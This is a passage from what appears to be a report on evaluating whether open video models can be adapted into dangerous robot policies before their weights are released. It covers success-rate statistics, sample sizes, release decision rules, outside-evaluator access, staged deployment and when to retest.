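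The developer also sets an alert level of 30 percent, 20 percentage points below the threshold, because a low-budget first attempt may use a poor training method. *ZERITH V2.5* (Han, Ruby and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the training method mattered when turning the open video model Wan2.2 into a robot policy. It compared two schedules with the same demonstrations and total number of training updates. Training on video prediction alone for the first tenth of the updates, before adding actions, raised success by 17.6 to 19.2 percentage points over training on both from the start. Training on both from the start still did worse after 50,000 updates than the better schedule did after 30,000.

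The evaluators first train a standard action head on four amounts of data, then run 200 simulated attempts with each resulting policy.

| Demonstrations | Successes out of 200 | Rate, percent | 95% interval, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 12 | 6 | 3 to 10 |
| 50 | 20 | 10 | 7 to 15 |
| 100 | 34 | 17 | 12 to 23 |
| 200 | 52 | 26 | 20 to 32 |

The error bars are Wilson intervals, which remain reliable when success is rare. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) gives the formula:

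( p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

where p̂ is the observed success rate, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval.

To find the trend, the evaluators can use a method from *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), which fits

log( p / (1 − p) ) = α + β log₂ d

where p is the probability of success and d is the number of demonstrations. In this example, each doubling of the data multiplies the odds of success by about 1.77. Extending the curve to the attacker's 400 demonstrations gives a success rate of 39 percent, with an interval from 29 to 49.

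The evaluators have two reasons to escalate, even though the policy trained on 200 demonstrations scored 26 percent, which is below the alert level. The interval for that score reaches 32 percent, and the curve predicts 39 percent with the attacker's data. Evaluators who looked only at the score might have stopped. The curve's interval covers only chance in the test attempts, but two training runs on the same data can produce policies of different quality, so the evaluators should repeat each run a few times. They also can't be sure that the trend will continue beyond the last point.

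They now use the full budget, including all 400 demonstrations. They train on video first, retrain the whole generator and try a larger action head. The best policy succeeds in 60 percent of 400 attempts (interval 55 to 65 percent). The best public generator, adapted with the same budget, succeeds in 45 percent (interval 40 to 50 percent). The difference is 15 points, with an interval from about 8 to 22.

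Robot researchers usually run far fewer attempts. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, put the usual range at 10 to 60. According to *RoboLab* (2026), the paper behind NVIDIA's benchmark, ten attempts at a task give an error of about 30 points either way when the success rate is near 50 percent, and 100 attempts reduce it to about 10. For comparing two policies with success rates p₁ and p₂, the standard formula for the number of attempts each one needs is

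n = ( 1.96 √( 2p̄(1 − p̄) ) + 0.842 √( p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ) )² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p̄ is the average of p₁ and p₂. This gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. *Physical AI* (2026) puts the requirement for separating 60 from 70 percent at about 356 attempts per policy, which agrees with the formula. Separating 40 from 50 percent takes 388 per policy, or 776 in all. Checking whether a single policy at 40 percent is below a fixed threshold of 50 takes only about 194, because the threshold itself has no sampling error.

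Evaluators can reduce the number of attempts they need. Snyder and colleagues check the results after every attempt and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, which saved up to 70 percent of the attempts in their tests. Giving partial credit also reduces the number. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes a comparison of policies in which establishing a difference took 80 attempts when each was scored only as a success or failure, but 18 with a continuous score.

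The developer should write down its decision rule before it sees any results. For open weights, a reasonable rule would be:

- If the whole interval at full budget is below 30 percent, publish the weights and record the date, budget and methods.
- If any of the interval from the cheap adaptation is at or above 30 percent, escalate.
- If any of the interval after escalation is at or above 50 percent, treat the model as having crossed the threshold.
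- If the interval after escalation lies below 50 percent but reaches 30, delay publication until outside evaluators have tried other methods.

Here the new model has clearly crossed the threshold, and the public model probably hasn't. Publishing the new model's weights would give an attacker a capability they can't already get, so the developer should keep the weights private and add safeguards.

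The evaluators also have to check the simulator. *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026) found that five of its 200 scenes recorded a success after about 0.3 seconds, before the robot had really done anything, so a policy that never moved would have scored 2.5 percent. The researchers excluded those scenes and watched a recording of every claimed success. Results from standard starting positions can also mislead. Guo and colleagues found that most policies in their comparison scored above 94 percent on the ordinary LIBERO tasks but did not do as well in unfamiliar conditions. The evaluators should therefore move the objects around, and then make about 100 attempts with a real arm, since simulators often model contact inaccurately.

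### Outside evaluators and staged release

A developer that wants to release a model has an incentive not to look very hard for reasons to withhold it. Outside evaluators can help, but they often get too little access to adapt the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access. With black-box access, evaluators can only send prompts and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each word or some of the model's features. White-box access lets them examine the whole model and fine-tune it.

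Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access may be enough for a minor update, while white-box access may be appropriate when a model's abilities increase sharply or a release decision depends on the results. An evaluator who wants to train an action head along with the generator needs white-box access, so a new kind of output should count as a major change even if ordinary benchmark scores stay the same. The evaluator also needs enough time for the training. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas training the generator alone took about two weeks in Video Policy.

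Deeper access creates security risks, because evaluators could leak the developer's secrets or misuse a version of the model that doesn't refuse harmful requests. Developers can reduce these risks with structured access, which lets evaluators use a model's internals through a controlled interface without receiving the weights. To test an adapted model, evaluators could send their training code and robot data to the developer, which would run the training on its own machines and send back the trained policy's actions during the test.

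Developers can also widen access gradually. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists staged deployment among the methods that need more research, along with tests in which evaluators tamper with a model before its weights become public. A company with a video model could first let customers only prompt it, then offer a service that trains action heads on their robot data, and publish the weights last. At each stage, the company would see what people try to build while it can still change its plans. A patient attacker could wait for the weights, so this works better for discovering unexpected uses than for catching determined criminals.

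### Objections to wider testing

An evaluation doesn't need to test every possible adaptation, a list that some developers will say is endless. Far fewer outputs could help someone do serious harm, and one test can cover many related adapters. DreamZero's transfer to a second robot with little extra data suggests that evaluators don't have to test every robot arm on the market. They will still miss some adaptations. In November 2026, *GenPA* (2026) described a way to turn an image generator directly into a robot policy without training it to predict future frames. Evaluators who assumed that only video generators and VLMs could control robots would have left image generators out.

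Cost is a more practical concern. *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* puts the computing for its test at $3.50. The 1,600 simulated attempts in the example equal eight tests of that size, which would cost $28, or $2,800 if a large video model needed a hundred times as much computing. Training Video Policy's generator took two weeks on eight A100 processors. That is 2,688 processor-hours, or about $5,400 at an assumed price of $2 an hour. Paying engineers to build the tasks and collect the demonstrations would cost far more. A large company can afford this for a few adaptations per model, but a university group might not be able to. Shared test tasks would help, and a small developer could start with the cheap screens.

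Companies that adapt a model should test the particular machine they sell, because only the adapter knows which robot the model will control and what it will be used for. Model developers might also argue that testing should be the adapter's responsibility alone, but an attacker won't test, and the AI laws described earlier don't require most small adapters to. Casper and colleagues add that open models often pass between many parties in several countries, which makes it hard to determine who is accountable for harm. The original developer should therefore test for general ability, since only it can act before the weights are public.

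Building a dangerous version of a model to test it is risky. Someone could steal the adapted model, and a detailed report would show others how to build it. Evaluators can limit these risks by using harmless proxy tasks, keeping the adapted weights on isolated machines, deleting them after the test, and publishing the scores without the full method. A robot policy that pours coloured water adds little danger, because similar policies are already public. The risk is much greater in biology, where training on the most dangerous data could create the tool that the evaluation is meant to guard against. Evaluators there may do better to test on related, safer data and accept a less certain answer.

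Finally, a negative result gets less reliable as methods improve. The schedule in *ZERITH V2.5* came out in November 2026, and a test from October could have missed nearly 20 points of ability. Attackers may also have better data than the evaluators. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) gives the example of a state with a private database of software flaws. A negative result should therefore state its date, budget and methods, and developers should test again when:

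- the model gains a new input or output, or more people get access to its weights or fine-tuning
- a new public method raises the score of a standard reference model by, say, 10 points
- someone publishes data or a trained policy that would save an attacker much of the assumed budget
- a much better planner becomes available to pair with the model
- an incident shows that people are using the model in a way the tests didn't cover
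- six months have passed since the last test

The reference model saves work because evaluators can try each new method on one small public model before they retest everything else. If retesting gives a worse result, the developer of a closed model can add safeguards or withdraw access, but the developer of an open model can only use the result to inform the next release and warn others, such as suppliers of laboratory materials. A developer that publishes weights therefore needs a wider safety buffer, since its decision has to remain sound for as long as people keep copies.
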